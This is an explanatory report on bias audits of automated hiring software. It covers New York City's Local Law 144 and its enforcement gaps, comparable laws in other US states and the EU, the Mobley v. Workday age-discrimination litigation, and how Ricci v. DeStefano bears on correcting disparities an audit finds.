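New York City requires employers to publish reports much like this one. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to make bias audits of commercial decision software compulsory, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its accompanying rules, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool has to:

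- have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but does not have to examine age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. The official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that an employer need not take any specific action after a bad result. Other discrimination laws still apply.

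If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Those shares can differ greatly from the shares the employer selects. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 20 people, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

The city's worked examples show other weaknesses. In one, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but the difference between them has a z-score of 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rules do not require that calculation. Another example has only 168 applicants, and one group has just four men, three of whom scored above the median. If only two had, the group's ratio would have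 been 0.67 instead of 1.0.

An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but she still has to publish the group's size and selection rate. Because the limit is a percentage, it does not allow her to omit the ratio for the four men. In a pool of a million applications, it would allow her to omit the ratio for a group of almost 20,000.

### Pooled data and test data

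The rules normally require *historical data*, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that pools other employers' records if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adds that the employers need not have used the tool for the same type of position. The hotel chain could therefore comply by contributing 3 percent of the applications.

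If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use *test data*, which the rules define as any data that is not historical. The department has set no standard for test data or for statistical significance. It also forbids auditors to infer race or sex, so an employer that never asked applicants for this information cannot estimate it from names and addresses.

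Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 percent of published audit reports used test data, 75 percent used historical data, and the rest left the source unclear. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither audit provides useful evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

Pooling of data across employers was harder to detect. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures and probably drew on the same analyses. A job applicant at one of these companies could not tell how much of the data, if any, described that company's own hiring.

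### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, searching as a job seeker might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the 95 percent broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions said it did not. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because a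 missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

The published results are probably better than those of a typical tool. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. In a related set of interviews, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day only if the city finds out.

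By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because an audit with 30 ratios is counted even if only one is low. The larger collection also had serious gaps. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in 62 percent the researchers could not identify the job. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool.

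### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged that the city had not enforced the law effectively between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. They also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department.

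Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI, which sells these audits and conducted the ones with the duplicated HireVue figures. They also report that the 32 companies in the city's check came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The check therefore could not have found an employer that published nothing, which is the most worrying violation given Wright and colleagues' results.

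The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to train staff, track complaints and seek technical advice when reviewing audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it received so few. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain, so the department will probably keep missing employers that post nothing. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

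### What other laws require

Few other laws require a published audit by an outsider. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring or promotion. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

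Under Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that an automated tool made the decision. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the starting date as October 1, 2026. The duty to notify applicants and employees about such tools begins on October 1, 2027, according to Cunningham and Witt. The law does not require a bias audit, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence.

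California takes a similar approach to evidence. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They do not require testing, but if someone sues, the quality, scope and date of any testing are relevant, as is the employer's response to the results. An employer that commissions an audit and ignores a bad finding may therefore weaken its defence.

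As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law went further by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assess them every year for the risk of discrimination, though it did not require them to hire an outside auditor. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, which gave them another session to revise it. Anyone relying on the law should check its current text and start date, because summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date.

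Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems such as hiring and credit software must examine their training and test data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Developers of hiring and credit systems normally assess their own compliance. Organisations that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies and lenders must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

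These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for hiring and credit systems is December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also broadens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That should help auditors, because EU privacy law otherwise restricts the use of data on ethnicity and disability.

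### What Mobley v. Workday turns on

An applicant who sues has to prove more than a low impact ratio. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says that the plaintiffs' age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* requires them to show a significant disparate impact on people over 40, identify a specific practice, and offer evidence that the practice caused the impact. Even then, the defendant can win an age case by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is an easier defence than business necessity.

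In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let people over 40 join the age claim through a *collective action*, in which each person has to opt in. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Lin replied that they shared the central question of whether Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants had a disparate impact on older people. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations. She noted that Workday could later ask her to break up the collective, and that she would then examine the evidence more strictly.

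Workday did so on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features assessed the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined. The records Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If the court has no other evidence on these points, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove a disparate impact on older applicants, whatever the software did.

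Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts cannot show whether older applicants did worse where the feature was on. To find out, an analyst would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, preferably before and after an employer switched the feature on. The analyst would need each applicant's age, or an estimate from something like the year they left school, and a log of which applications the software had assessed.

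The complaint also alleges that one Workday feature used pymetrics, whose hiring games Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday's lawyers said the feature only connects employers to other companies' tools. Even if the allegation is right, the pymetrics study is not direct evidence of age discrimination, because it compared applicants by race and sex.

Workday has tested its own tools for bias, but the plaintiffs may never see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected the data, partly because Workday's lawyers had selected it. A company that tests through its lawyers can therefore sometimes keep a bad result private. It may lose that protection if it cites the tests in its defence, because US courts generally do not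 let a party rely on privileged material selectively.

### Rulings in 2026 and the March hearing

Lin has allowed most of the main claims to continue. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

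On June 22 Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. If so, the state's law can cover that conduct even when the applicant lives outside the state. Lin also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, a company that carries out regulated hiring functions for an employer can be directly liable for its own part in them.

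In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the software used medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for disability. But Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

At the hearing on March 9, 2027, the court will consider Workday's request to break up the age collective and the plaintiffs' request to bring other claims as a class. If the court grants Workday's request, members of the collective would have to pursue their age claims individually, and few rejected applicants could afford their own expert analysis.

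### Can an employer fix what an audit finds?

An organisation that finds a disparity may worry that correcting it is also illegal. The worry comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case about New Haven's firefighters. In 2003, the city gave written promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. Everyone who scored high enough for the vacant lieutenant posts was white. The city discarded the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

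The Court ruled for the firefighters five to four, holding that the city had acted because of race and could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. Beyond the gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

Kroll and colleagues warn that relying on audits carries a legal risk. If an organisation runs an algorithm, finds a disparate impact and then corrects the results, a court may analyse the correction in the same way as New Haven's decision. They conclude that it is safer to design the algorithm to avoid discrimination from the start.

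Kim thinks this reads too much into the case. New Haven discarded the results of identifiable people who had studied for a particular exam and expected the city to honour them. An employer that changes its software for future applicants doesn't deprive anyone in this way, because nobody is entitled to have an employer keep using a particular algorithm. On her reading, *Ricci* restricts what an employer does with results it already has, but leaves it free to audit a system and replace it.

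Kim's reading fits the decision better. The Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. An appeals court made a similar distinction in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013). A white police officer had done well on a promotion exam before the city switched to a new one. The court rejected his claim because the city had overhauled its testing rather than thrown out one set of results.

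But screening software runs continuously, so the line between designing a test and changing its results is less clear than it was for a written exam. How an employer makes the change also matters.

| Change after an audit | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Remove an unjustified input for all future applicants | Safest, and consistent with *Ricci* |
| Choose a model with a smaller gap before the next vacancy opens | Defensible on Kim's reading, but opponents may call the choice race-based |
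| Discard a completed ranking because of its racial results | Close to what New Haven did, so it needs a strong basis in evidence |
| Add points or lower the cut-off for one race | Prohibited for employment tests by the Civil Rights Act of 1991 |

Later developments have made race-conscious changes riskier. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that white, male or heterosexual workers face the same standard of proof as anyone else in a discrimination case. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion makes federal agencies more likely to object to such changes. Neither the ruling nor the opinion has overruled the distinction between changing past results and redesigning a test.

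The audit can help an employer stay on the right side of that distinction. An impact ratio alone would not give the employer a strong basis in evidence for the change. It has much better grounds if the auditor also shows that the input causing the gap does not predict job performance, or that another model works equally well with a smaller gap.

In the case of the screening program that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than two years, the employer should keep the old version and its records, since a court may ask for both. It should then check whether people with long gaps do the job worse. If they don't, it can drop the rule for everyone, test the new version for disparities between men and women and between other groups, and use it from the next vacancy.

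That does not help the women the old rule rejected. If the job is still open, the employer can invite everyone the rule excluded, including men, to apply again, and nobody already chosen would lose a place.
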